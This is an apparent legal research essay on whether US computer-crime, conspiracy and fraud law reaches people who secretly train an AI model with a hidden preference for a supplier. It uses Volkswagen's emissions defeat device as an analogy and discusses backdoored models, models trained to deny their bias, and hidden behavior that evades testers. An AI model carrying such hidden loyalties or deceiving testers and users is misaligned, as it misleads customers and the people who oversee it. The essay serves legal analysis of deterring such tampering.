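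*Thomas* doesn't settle whether a hidden behavior counts as damage. The government conceded that even some routine IT work does, and Costa assumed that the definition was as broad as Thomas said. In a footnote, though, he cited two narrower definitions from trial courts. In *United States v. Yucel* (2015), a prosecution over malware that let its buyers secretly control other people's computers, the judge said that damage occurs when a system no longer operates as it did when the owner acquired it and "has an unwanted characteristic." *Trademotion v. Marketcliq* (2012) required some loss in the completeness or usability of the data.

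*Yucel* helps prosecutors because a hidden preference for one supplier is an unwanted characteristic, at least when the company's leaders don't know about it. Computer-security specialists also use "integrity" to mean that nobody has improperly changed the data, and a federal statute on government information security defines it in much the same way. If an employee altered a payroll program to overpay friends by a few dollars a month, the program would still run smoothly, but few people would say its integrity was intact.

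The defense would rely on *Trademotion*, because the weights are complete and usable. It could add that every training run changes the weights, so the engineer produced only a slightly worse model. Unlike payroll, a supplier recommendation often has no right answer. Each of the model's suggestions might be defensible, so the prosecution would have to show impairment through how often the model made them. Training also commonly saves a new version and leaves the old one untouched, in which case no existing file has been harmed. If the judge still found the word ambiguous, the rule of lenity would favor the engineer.

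Both sides could cite *Van Buren*. Justice Barrett wrote that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms," such as the corruption of files, and are a poor fit for employees' misuse of information. Citing the Sixth Circuit's *Royal Truck & Trailer Sales and Service, Inc. v. Kraft* (2020), she described the Act as aimed at the typical consequences of hacking. An engineer who secretly alters a model has arguably corrupted a file, whereas an employee who leaks one has only misused it. Many of the decisions that read "integrity" narrowly also concerned employees who copied files without changing the originals, so they offer little guidance on employees who alter them.

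The prosecution would have the better argument if the engineer changed a model the company had already approved, because a court could compare the two versions and see what was lost. The case is weaker if the preference was present from the first build, since there was never a sound model to impair.

### Damage to customers' machines

Many customers would use the model through a website or an app, while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. Their computers would receive only text. Text is "information," so sending it is a transmission, but a misleading recommendation harms the computer that displays it no more than a deceptive email does. A customer who lost money by following the recommendation would have a complaint about deception, which the damage offense probably doesn't cover.

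If customers download the weights and run the model themselves, they have installed a program with a hidden unwanted characteristic, which is closer to *Yucel*. But the malware in that case gave an outsider control of the whole machine, while a rigged model leaves everything else on the computer unchanged. The defense would compare the model to a shopping guide secretly written by one of the shops. Prosecution would be easier if the model could act on the customer's behalf. If it rewrote the customer's own purchasing records to favor the preferred firm, for example, it would have altered existing data.

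A developer can't authorize damage to somebody else's computer, which could matter when the developer's own leaders ordered the tampering. Customers agreed to install the model, but *Thomas* suggests that agreeing to a program isn't agreeing to every harm hidden inside it. In 2018 a federal judge in California let iPhone owners pursue a damage claim over Apple updates that slowed older phones, even though the owners had installed the updates themselves. Apple settled, so the claim never went to trial. A slower phone is also a much more obvious impairment than a biased answer.

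A Ninth Circuit ruling on AI agents leaves this theory open. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant used Amazon accounts with the account holders' permission. In August 2026 the court threw out an order against Perplexity, holding that access means "entering a computer system itself," according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The damage offense can be committed by causing a transmission, without access, so someone who ships a rigged model to customers couldn't rely on that holding.

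### What makes it a felony

A first offense of intentional damage is a misdemeanor, with up to a year in prison, unless it causes one of several listed harms. If it does, it is a felony with a maximum of ten years, or more if someone is seriously injured or dies. The two most relevant harms are a loss of at least $5,000 and damage to ten or more protected computers, each within a year. An attempt is a felony if the completed offense would have caused one of the listed harms.

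Suppose the hypothetical AI company discovers the supplier preference. Two engineers each spend 40 hours finding out what happened, which costs the company $8,000 at $100 an hour. Retraining from a clean version costs another $30,000. The company's 300 affected business customers have overpaid by an average of $200, or $60,000 altogether.

The Act defines loss as the reasonable costs of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, plus lost revenue and similar costs caused by an interruption of service. The company's $38,000 qualifies and is more than seven times what the felony requires. The customers' $60,000 probably doesn't qualify, because the service was never interrupted. If the company runs the model on 500 servers, the ten-computer test is also met, provided the altered weights count as damage to each server. The engineer could therefore rarely rely on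 the thresholds as a defense, but might be able to argue that the hidden behavior isn't "damage."

Courts disagree about whether investigation costs count as loss when there was no technological harm. In *Moxie Pest Control v. Nielsen* (10th Cir. 2026), Moxie alleged that a rival pest-control company had bribed Moxie's current and former sales representatives for password-protected sales data. A lower court dismissed the claim because Moxie had alleged no qualifying loss. The Tenth Circuit reversed, holding that spending more than $5,000 on an investigation was enough, even without corrupted data or damaged systems.

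McCarthy (2026), in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm*, described the Tenth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to reject the stricter view outright. Trial courts in the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits had increasingly required investigation costs to be tied to some harm to computers or data. He objected that a company can now turn almost any unwanted access into a federal claim by paying someone to investigate it, and he noted a case in which a man representing himself met the loss threshold with 25 hours of his own time. He expected the Ninth Circuit to take up the issue in Amazon's case, but the law firm ZwillGen reports that the court didn't decide it.

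The disagreement matters less to a prosecutor using § 1030(a)(5)(A). That offense already requires damage, so proving it also shows the technological harm that the stricter courts require. *Moxie* would help more with a private lawsuit based on unauthorized access, for example if the paid engineer had used a stolen password.

A private plaintiff can't rely on the ten-computer test, so it will usually need to show a loss of at least $5,000. A customer that spent $6,000 checking its past purchases for biased advice might meet that threshold in the Tenth Circuit, but under the damage offense it would still have to show that its own or the developer's computers were impaired. The Act also bars private suits over negligently designed software, so customers would have to prove that somebody put the preference in the model on purpose.

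## What if the company's own leaders order it?

An engineer who rigs a model alone probably lacks permission, but one who does so on the chief executive's orders has a better defense. The CFAA's damage offense covers only damage "without authorization," and an owner may generally alter or destroy its own files. An order from higher up looks more like the company's own decision, which makes it harder to charge anyone under computer-crime law.

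### Who can give a company's permission

A company can give permission only through people, and the law of agency determines whose acts count as the company's. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out that law as understood by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. It doesn't bind courts, but they often follow it. Employees have actual authority to do something when they reasonably believe, from what the company has said or done, that the company wants them to do it. Apparent authority depends on what other people reasonably believe. For example, a customer can assume that a company's sales director may sign an ordinary sales contract, and the contract binds the company even if an internal rule forbade the director to sign it.

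The CFAA has no rule about which officers can consent for a company. A court would probably look for actual authority, starting with the person who gave the order, since nobody can pass on a permission they don't have. Apparent authority is weak evidence that the company agreed, because it protects people who rely on appearances and can bind a company to a deal it never wanted. A team leader who tells a junior colleague to plant the supplier preference has no more right to do it than the lone engineer.

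A chief executive has much wider authority. An American corporation's board of directors has the power to manage the business but leaves everyday decisions to the chief executive. Courts generally accept that a chief executive can handle ordinary business without a board vote, while unusual steps such as selling the company need board approval. How a model answers shopping questions looks like ordinary business for an AI company, so the chief executive could probably order an openly advertised preference for a partner's products without asking the board.

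Many technology founders also control their companies' votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with extra voting rights, so he can replace its directors. But while the directors are in office, they decide on the company's behalf, and a founder who hid something from them would be hiding it from the company. In practice this may matter little, because directors who owe their seats to a founder may say afterwards that they would have agreed. If one person owns all the shares and is the only director, there is nobody else inside the company to deceive.

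### The executive's secret order

In the third version of the example, the prosecution's best argument is that hiding the change from the board invalidated the chief executive's permission. Under the Restatement, people who act for a company must not use its property for their own purposes without its consent. That consent counts only if the person seeking it acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the company's judgment. The board never heard about the preference or the chief executive's private stake in the favored firm. The order to keep quiet also suggests that the chief executive expected the board to refuse. The court in *Thomas* counted similar concealment against the defendant.

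Agency law's adverse-interest exception supports the same conclusion. Courts normally treat a senior officer's knowledge as the company's. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes the exception for knowledge that someone acquires through conduct "entirely adverse" to the company. If the exception applies, the chief executive's knowledge of the preference doesn't by itself mean that the board approved it.

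The exception is narrow. The Ninth Circuit's *Adverse Interest Exception*, a model instruction for civil juries, covers a person acting "solely" for their own purposes or those of a third party. If the favored firm also signed a profitable contract with the AI company, the chief executive could claim to have served both companies. A company may also be responsible if it later ratifies the conduct or knowingly benefits from it, or if an outsider dealt in good faith with someone acting within their authority. The chief executive's disloyalty therefore may not protect the company against claims by customers who trusted it.

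Courts developed these rules mainly to decide who bears a loss, so using them to establish a crime would be a big step. The defense would say that a company normally gives permission through its chief executive, and that abusing the position is a breach of duty for which the company can sue. It would also say that the prosecution was reviving *Citrin*, in which disloyalty alone ended an employee's authority. The prosecution could answer that it is applying *Thomas*, which makes permission depend on the particular act. On that view, the chief executive still has authority to run the company, but that authority never included rigging its product for private gain and hiding this from the board.

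The prosecution has the stronger argument here against the chief executive if it can prove the private stake and the concealment. It would still have to show that the hidden preference was "damage," which is at least as hard as in the lone engineer's case. It would also need the board to object. If the directors learn of the preference and decide to keep it, their approval shouldn't undo a completed offense, but a jury might take it as a sign that the company never minded.

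### The policy approved by the board

In the fourth version, the directors know everything and vote for the preference, so the company has consented to the change in its own model, and the damage offense no longer applies to the company's computers. Hiding the policy from customers doesn't change this, because customers have no authority over those computers.

The argument that directors have no power to authorize crimes works only if a law other than the damage offense, such as the law of fraud, already forbids the policy. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows corporations to conduct only lawful business. But under the damage offense, altering the model is a crime only if nobody with the power to permit it did so, so it would be circular to use that offense to show that the directors lacked the power.

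The board's consent doesn't cover customers' computers, so the damage offense could still apply if customers run the model themselves or let it change their records. If they receive only text, the board's consent probably rules out the offense.

### The engineer who obeys

American law gives employees no general defense that they were following orders. The Restatement describes an employee's duty to the company as a duty to follow lawful instructions. Fear of dismissal doesn't amount to duress, since courts generally limit that defense to threats of death or serious injury.

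An order can still show that the engineer lacked a guilty mind. If the chief executive calls the preference part of a partnership program and says that the lawyers have approved it, the engineer may honestly believe that the company has agreed. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which concerned doctors accused of prescribing opioids improperly, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a doctor knew the prescriptions were unauthorized or intended them to be. The drug statute is worded differently from the CFAA, but the engineer's lawyer could argue that "intentionally" in the CFAA's damage offense also covers the lack of authorization. An honest mistake would then be a defense even if it was unreasonable. An instruction never to mention the change to the board would make it much harder to believe that the engineer was honestly mistaken.

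Prosecutors could also charge the engineer and the chief executive with conspiracy. Under 18 U.S.C. § 371, two or more people commit a crime by agreeing to commit a federal offense, or to defraud the United States, if one of them then takes a step to advance the plan. That step can be legal in itself, such as scheduling a training run. The maximum sentence is five years. In some civil cases, courts treat a company and its staff as a single actor that can't conspire with itself, but they have generally refused to apply this rule to criminal conspiracy.

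If the company's consent makes the alteration lawful, agreeing to make it isn't a conspiracy to commit computer damage. Prosecutors would have to base a conspiracy charge on another offense, most obviously wire fraud, or on an agreement to defraud the United States.

In *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court said that defrauding the United States includes obstructing a lawful government function by "deceit, craft or trickery," even if the government loses no money. Directors who mislead only private customers don't obviously obstruct any government function. They may well obstruct one if they also agree to lie to an agency responsible for checking the model.

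### Volkswagen's hidden code

The closest precedent is Volkswagen's effort to sell diesel cars in the United States, where strict new limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. According to the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, whose statement of facts the company accepted, managers realized in 2006 that they couldn't build an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers. They had engineers adapt a software idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary.

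Regulators tested cars on rollers, following published driving patterns. Software in Volkswagen's cars recognized those patterns and kept emissions within the limits. On the road, it greatly reduced the emissions controls, and the cars sometimes released 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 585,000 vehicles with this software in the United States. The software hid the cars' emissions from testers much as a backdoor hides an AI model's behavior, although a backdoored model usually behaves well until a trigger appears, whereas these cars polluted until they detected a test.

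Several engineers objected. In May 2006, one warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was "pure" cheating on the test cycle and couldn't be used in the American project. That autumn, lower-level engineers took their concerns to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which was wearing out their exhaust systems. They used a document to explain the problem to two senior managers, and each manager told them to destroy it.

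The engineers then improved the software to also check whether the steering wheel was turning, which it doesn't do when a car is tested on rollers. A senior manager approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance, and its employees told customers and regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars.

The Volkswagen case falls between the executive's secret order and the board's policy. The plea agreement describes approval by senior employees below Volkswagen's management board, and it doesn't show that the board voted for the scheme. The managers were also pursuing one of the company's strategic goals, whereas the chief executive in the example has a private motive.

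Volkswagen admitted that its employees had acted within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. That is enough to make a company criminally liable under federal law, which has allowed such prosecutions since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Under the same test, an AI company could be criminally responsible for a fraud that its board approved, but probably not for one committed by a lone engineer who meant only to help a private investment. The company's liability for the chief executive's secret order would depend on whether the executive intended the company to gain anything.

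### The charges and the sentences

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, none of them a computer crime. They were obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents; using false statements to import the cars; and conspiracy under § 371 to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. Prosecutors could have tried to argue that the maintenance update damaged customers' computers without their permission, but they had easier charges available.

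The Clean Air Act made the deception much easier to prosecute. Volkswagen couldn't sell a car without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the EPA wouldn't certify a car with a "defeat device," meaning software or equipment that weakened the emissions controls in normal driving without an accepted justification. Volkswagen had to describe the relevant controls in its applications, but its employees concealed the device. The Clean Air Act crime in the conspiracy charge was making false statements or omissions in required documents. The ban on defeat devices made those omissions material, but prosecutors didn't charge installing the software as a separate crime.

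Volkswagen received a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, three years of probation and an independent monitor, and it agreed to pay another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The fine range under the sentencing guidelines was $17 billion to $34 billion. The plea agreement took about 20% off the bottom of that range for cooperation and credited roughly $11 billion that Volkswagen was paying to car owners and an environmental fund. The involvement or willful ignorance of high-level staff was one factor that raised the range. Under the CFAA, senior involvement would instead help the defense by making the conduct look authorized.

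James Liang, an engineer whose job included calibrating the software to recognize the American tests, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and cooperated with investigators. Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, although prosecutors had sought no more than three years and $20,000, according to DW's *Detroit court* (2017).

Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, did not help design the software and admitted learning of it only in the summer of 2015. That August, "on the instructions of management," he met regulators twice and hid the reason for the high emissions, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and a Clean Air Act violation, and Cox sentenced him to seven years in prison and a $400,000 fine, the maximum under his plea deal. Schmidt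 had written to the judge that Volkswagen had "misused" him. The company's instructions protected neither him nor Liang, though Liang's cooperation and Schmidt's admitted obstruction help explain why their sentences differed.

In August 2015, Volkswagen managers approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting with Californian regulators. One employee ignored the script and told the regulators that some cars treated emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. An engineer ordered to rig a model has the same choice, though usually no regulator is already asking questions.

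German courts took longer. In May 2025, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden received two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences. The defendants have appealed, so the verdicts aren't final. According to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, another trial has begun against six defendants accused of failing to stop production and marketing despite knowing about the software. Hearings could continue until December 2028.

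Prosecutors have had less success against chief executives. Rupert Stadler, who formerly ran Audi, was convicted of fraud, and the conviction is final. He received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million. The case against Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive when the scandal broke, is on hold because of his health, and he denies any criminal responsibility. The four people convicted in 2025 regard themselves as scapegoats, according to AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. The Volkswagen cases are clearer evidence that courts will punish people who carry out a deception than that they will punish the people in overall charge.

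A dispute over Stadler's civil liability also bears on whether consent counts when the people giving it lack the facts. Volkswagen's shareholders approved a deal in which he would pay €4.1 million and the company would drop further claims. A court in Celle voided the deal because shareholders hadn't received enough information about what he could afford, according to cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*. Volkswagen disagrees with the ruling, which rests on German company law and wouldn't bind an American judge. But a prosecutor arguing that an uninformed board hasn't consented would be making a similar point.

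### What would an AI defeat device be?

American law doesn't require developers to obtain a certificate before selling a general-purpose AI model, so they file no direct counterpart to the application in which Volkswagen concealed its software. The emissions rules might still be a useful template because they didn't ban every control that responded to conditions. A carmaker could include one that protected the engine from damage, but it had to describe and justify it. A similar rule could let developers train a model to respond differently to children, or to favor a business partner, as long as they disclosed it.

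The comparison with Volkswagen is weaker for testing. Its engineers built a distinct function that they could describe in a document, whereas a trained preference may not be a separate component that anyone could list. Emissions also have a numerical limit. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by testing three cars on the road, where two emitted up to about 40 times the limit. No comparable standard exists for how often a model should recommend one supplier.

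Even an explicit ban may not lead to prosecutions. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) explains that the part of the Clean Air Act covering vehicles provides for civil enforcement but specifies no criminal penalties. Prosecutors had nevertheless used another part of the Act to charge people who reprogrammed emissions systems.

In January 2026, the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to stop bringing criminal cases over tampering with car emissions controls and to drop the pending ones, on the theory that the tampering was only a civil offense. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The dispute concerned aftermarket devices and didn't undermine the false-statement theory used against Volkswagen. But if an AI law banned hidden loyalties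 without stating a criminal penalty, the Justice Department could likewise treat violations as only civil offenses.

Lying to the government can be a crime even without a licensing system. A general federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, covers knowing and willful falsehoods about material facts in matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, including some falsehoods that people volunteer. If a federal agency testing the model asked whether it secretly favored any company, and an executive who knew of the board's policy said no, that answer could be a crime. An agreement among the directors to give that answer could also be a crime. If no agency asks, the directors have deceived only the customers, and any criminal case would probably have to rest on fraud.

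## Is it fraud?

Permission matters much less in a fraud case than in a computer-crime case, because a company's directors can't consent on behalf of the customers they mislead. The main federal offense is wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

To prove wire fraud, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant intended to defraud someone, devised a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements or promises, and used an interstate wire communication to carry it out. The falsehood must also be material, which roughly means that it could influence the recipient's decision. The wire communication is easy to prove, since it can be an email, a card payment or a request to a model on a server in another state. The scheme doesn't have to succeed, so a prosecutor could bring charges even if the hypothetical AI company caught the supplier preference before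 any customer lost money.

The phrase "money or property" causes most of the difficulty. Someone who plants a secret loyalty may want only influence, which the Supreme Court doesn't regard as property.

### Bridge lanes and building contracts

Federal appeals courts once let prosecutors use the fraud statutes to protect many intangible interests, including the public's right to an honest election. In *McNally v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that the statutes protect only property. Congress responded with 18 U.S.C. § 1346, which restored protection for one intangible interest, the right to someone's "honest services."

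The Court applied the property rule strictly in *Kelly v. United States* (2020). Allies of New Jersey Governor Chris Christie wanted to punish the mayor of Fort Lee for not supporting Christie's reelection. They cut the town's reserved toll lanes at the George Washington Bridge from three to one and pretended to be running a traffic study. The Court unanimously overturned the fraud convictions because the officials had exercised regulatory power in reallocating the lanes, not taken property. The scheme had also used the paid time of engineers and toll collectors. The Court accepted that an employer has a property interest in its workers' labor, but held that the cost of that labor was incidental because obtaining it was not the scheme's goal.

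The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ciminelli v. United States et al* (2023) matters more for employees. Louis Ciminelli ran a construction company and paid a well-connected lobbyist at least $100,000 a year. The lobbyist and a board member of the nonprofit awarding state-funded building work helped him tailor the bidding rules to his company, which won a $750 million project. At trial, prosecutors relied entirely on the "right-to-control" theory, arguing that the scheme had deprived the nonprofit of economic information it needed to decide how to use its assets.

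The Court unanimously rejected the theory, because the law has not traditionally treated such information as property. Justice Thomas wrote that if it were property, almost any deceptive act could become a federal crime. One of his examples was an earlier conviction that rested on an employee's undisclosed conflict of interest. The lone engineer, who owns shares in the favored firm, has the same kind of conflict. The AI company would have wanted to know about the shares, but after *Ciminelli*, hiding them isn't enough for wire fraud.

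### When somebody pays the engineer

Section 1346 doesn't require any loss of property. Its limits come from *Skilling v. United States* (2010). Prosecutors had accused Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, of misleading shareholders about the company's finances and profiting through his pay and share sales. To avoid striking § 1346 down as too vague, the Supreme Court confined it to bribes and kickbacks. The Court rejected the government's request to include undisclosed self-dealing, where employees secretly pursue their own financial interests while appearing to serve their employer.

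Section 1346 therefore doesn't cover the lone engineer or the chief executive whose only motive is a private stake. It does cover the paid engineer, because the favored firm gives money in return for misuse of the job. This can seem odd, since an engineer who rigs a model to protect $1 million of stock commits no honest-services fraud, while one who does the same work for a $5,000 payment probably does. If the firm gave the engineer the stock in exchange for the work, the stock would be the bribe.

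Because the offense does not require anyone to lose property, it also covers tampering for political purposes. If a campaign paid the engineer to slant a model's answers about an election, the prosecutor would need to prove the payment, the bargain and the breach of duty, but not that any voter lost money. The person who paid could face the same charge or one of conspiracy under 18 U.S.C. § 1349, which has the same 20-year maximum.

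Most of the well-known cases involve public officials, but § 1346 also covers private employees. The Supreme Court noted in *Skilling* that an employee's duty of loyalty to an employer is usually beyond dispute. In *United States v. Rybicki* (2003), the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of lawyers who had paid insurance adjusters to speed up claims, although prosecutors didn't try to show that the insurers had overpaid. Some other appeals courts have asked whether a private employee could foresee economic harm to the employer. That test would rarely help the paid engineer, since a company caught selling rigged advice could easily lose customers.

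Contractors are a little harder. In *United States v. Milovanovic* (2012), translators on contract to Washington State took bribes to help people cheat on driving tests. The Ninth Circuit held that a relationship of trust could be enough, even without a formal fiduciary relationship. The Supreme Court set an outer limit in *Percoco v. United States* (2023). Joseph Percoco, a former aide to New York's governor, took money to influence a state agency while he was running the governor's reelection campaign and held no public office. The Court rejected the theory that private citizens owe the public honest services merely because they "control" or "dominate" government business, in the words of Wilson Sonsini's *Supreme Court Uses New York Corruption Cases to Teach Fraud Lessons*. An engineer's duty to an employer doesn't depend on such informal influence.

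A more recent case has left the scope of private duties less certain. In 2023 a jury convicted Hernán Lopez, a former Fox executive, and Full Play, a sports marketing company, of bribing South American soccer officials for broadcasting rights. The trial judge acquitted them after *Percoco* and *Ciminelli*. According to Vinson & Elkins' *Offside! Federal Judge Overturns FIFA Convictions*, she found no precedent for applying honest-services fraud to foreign commercial bribery. The Second Circuit reversed her in July 2025, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in January 2026 after the Justice Department decided to drop the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *FIFA Bribery, Money Laundering Ruling Vacated by Supreme Court* (2026).

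The government never said that the Second Circuit was wrong. In *Brief for the United States*, Sauer and Laing (2025) said only that dismissal was in the interests of justice. Brooklyn prosecutors told the trial judge in a letter, *United States v. Hernan Lopez and Full Play Group* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), that she could consider the ruling's reasoning but not treat it as precedent. They later won the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *World Cup Bribery Convictions at Risk as US Wins Dismissals*. In Bloomberg Government's *US Attorney Dropped FIFA Bribery Case at Trump Official’s Behest*, a lawyer for another defendant in the soccer cases argued that if the solicitor general couldn't defend the theory, the whole Department should rethink it. That is a defense lawyer's view, and dropping one case doesn't change the statute.

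The soccer defendants also asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a bribe counts as fraud only if some other law forbids it, but the Court never answered. Their objection was strong because commercial bribery isn't a crime in Paraguay, where the soccer federation is based, as the Cato Institute's *Lopez v. United States; Full Play Group, S.A. v. United States* points out in supporting Lopez. It would be much weaker for an engineer in California, where state law makes it a crime for employees to corruptly accept more than $250 from an outsider in return for misusing their position.

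### Painting a bridge under false pretenses

If the board approves the preference, nobody has bribed anyone, and the prosecutor has to show that the company used a lie to get its customers' money. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) makes that much easier to prove.

Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for Alpha, a painting company that won work on a Philadelphia bridge and train station. Pennsylvania's transportation department required bidders to give part of the work to a "disadvantaged" business, and Kousisis promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from one. But the business only passed invoices back and forth for a fee. Alpha did the painting well and made a gross profit of more than $20 million. A jury convicted Alpha and Kousisis of wire fraud, and they appealed, arguing that the department had received work worth what it paid.

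The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Justice Barrett wrote that the statute forbids obtaining money by deception and doesn't mention loss. An art collector who pays the full price for a sculpture has still "obtained" it. She also relied on old cases about false pretenses. In an 1840 Maine case, a man traded away a horse that he falsely called "the Charley," and the court upheld his conviction although he claimed that the horse was just as good as the real Charley. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that under this fraudulent-inducement theory, the victims' injury is having spent money in reliance on lies.

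Suppose the AI company tells business customers that its model recommends suppliers on merit. The board then votes for the hidden preference, and the company keeps selling subscriptions with the same promise. Under *Kousisis*, it is not a complete defense that the model is worth the price. The directors could also argue that they wanted the favored firm's goodwill and that the subscription money was incidental, as the labor was in *Kelly*, but that argument is weak for a business that depends on subscriptions. Money only has to be *an* object of the scheme, so having another motive doesn't help.

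Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Kousisis* but wanted to keep a traditional limit, under which a lie isn't criminal fraud if the buyer gets what the seller promised. His example was a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction and then does the job perfectly. The directors would probably lose under his test too, because customers paid for impartial advice and didn't get it. His disagreement with the majority would matter more if the model were impartial and the company had lied only about who its investors were.

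People who use a free version of the model pay no subscription fee, although they might spend money with the favored firm.

### What the lone engineer might be taking

Customers' subscription payments are a poor basis for charging the lone engineer with fraud. The money goes to the AI company, which would have received it anyway, and the engineer has no particular interest in it. A prosecutor would have to find some other money or property that the engineer was trying to obtain.

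The engineer's salary might count as property obtained by fraud, since an employer who knew about the rigged model would have stopped paying it. In *United States v. Yates* (2021), however, the Ninth Circuit distinguished a scheme to get a new or higher salary from one that merely avoids dismissal, and said the latter isn't property fraud. In *United States v. Guertin* (2023), the D.C. Circuit also threw out charges against a Foreign Service officer accused of lying on security-clearance forms to keep his job. Both decisions came before *Kousisis*, in which Barrett listed *Guertin* among the rulings whose position on economic loss the Court rejected. Still, the distinction in *Yates* doesn't depend on loss, so it may well survive.

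The salary theory works better against an infiltrator. A person who lies in a job interview to get inside an AI company and plant a backdoor obtains a new salary by deception. Prosecutors have already charged people with wire-fraud conspiracy for helping North Koreans get remote technology jobs under stolen identities.

Compute, the processing time on the company's chips, is also valuable. If the engineer used the company's cluster to train a private model for sale, obtaining compute would be the purpose of the scheme. In the running example, the compute looks more like the toll collectors' time in *Kelly*, because the engineer uses it only to change the model's behavior. Compute also may not count as traditional property. In 1977 Virginia's highest court overturned a graduate student's larceny conviction partly because computer time wasn't something a person could steal under the law at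 the time.

A more ambitious argument is that the engineer took part of the model itself. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a *Wall Street Journal* reporter told brokers in advance what his column would say, and the Supreme Court held that he had taken the newspaper's property by depriving it of the exclusive use of its confidential information. The Court compared this to embezzlement, in which people take for their own use something entrusted to them. A prosecutor could say the same about an engineer who makes the company's model work for somebody else. But the company still has its model and nobody else can run it, so its loss is control over how the model behaves. The argument therefore seems close to the theory the Court rejected in *Ciminelli*.

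*Carpenter* would apply more directly if the engineer told the favored firm how the model ranks suppliers, or sent the firm customers' queries. Even then, the information may need to have commercial value to the company. In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), an employee of the digital-art marketplace OpenSea had secretly bought items shortly before the site featured them on its homepage. The Second Circuit vacated his conviction because the jury was told it could convict even if the information had no commercial value to OpenSea.

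The most promising property for a fraud charge is the money customers spend with the favored firm. The engineer owns shares in that firm and wants customers to buy from it, so their payments are an aim of the scheme. Courts generally don't require the money to go to the defendant personally. Under *Kousisis*, the scheme can be fraud even if customers paid a fair price. The theory would also apply to the chief executive in the third version, who has the same kind of stake.

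The weak point in this theory is proving a falsehood. An engineer who rigs a model does something similar to a shop assistant who deceives customers by tampering with the employer's scale, but a scale has a correct reading and a recommendation may not. If the rigged model invents facts, such as a delivery record the firm doesn't have, the engineer has arranged for customers to receive false statements. If every fact is true and only the ranking is skewed, the prosecutor has to argue that a recommendation implies an honest comparison. Most people who ask for advice would agree, but no court appears to have decided the question for an AI model.

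An engineer who owns no shares and wants only to spread an ideology would be very hard to convict of wire fraud. If the model gives slightly slanted political answers and nobody pays the engineer for it, the scheme involves deception but has no money or property to obtain.

### Silence and half-truths

Customers could also claim that the company itself deceived them. If the company says nothing about how its model chooses suppliers, a fraud case is difficult, because sellers usually don't have to volunteer everything a buyer would like to know. There are exceptions for people in positions of trust, such as an adviser who owes a client loyalty. Some courts also treat active concealment as equivalent to a lie. Training the model to deny that it favors a supplier when a customer asks would probably count as active concealment.

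A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads because of what it omits. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court gave the example of an old New York land sale. The seller told the buyer about two roads that the city might build near the property but not about a third that might run through the middle of it. A seller who describes part of a risk can be liable for leaving out the more serious part.

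The wire fraud statute covers "fraudulent" representations as well as false ones, and "fraudulent" has a long common-law history that includes half-truths. The statute on false statements to banks is narrower because it uses only the word "false." In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man who had borrowed $219,000 told debt collectors that he had borrowed $110,000. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the bank statute doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true.

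AI companies publish a great deal that could count as a statement of this kind. Many release documentation, often called model cards or system cards, that describes how they trained and tested a system. If a company writes in a card that staff trained the model to give accurate and helpful recommendations, but omits that they also trained it to favor one supplier, the description is a half-truth. If the company's leaders knew about the preference, a claim that the company had tested for commercial bias and found none would be a lie.

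Published behavior rules are more specific. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, has included a rule against models steering users toward an agenda of their own. A company that published such a rule while deliberately training its model to break it could reply that its rules are goals it doesn't always meet. That is a fair answer if the failure was accidental, but claiming a goal one doesn't have is also a false statement, and § 1343 expressly covers "promises."

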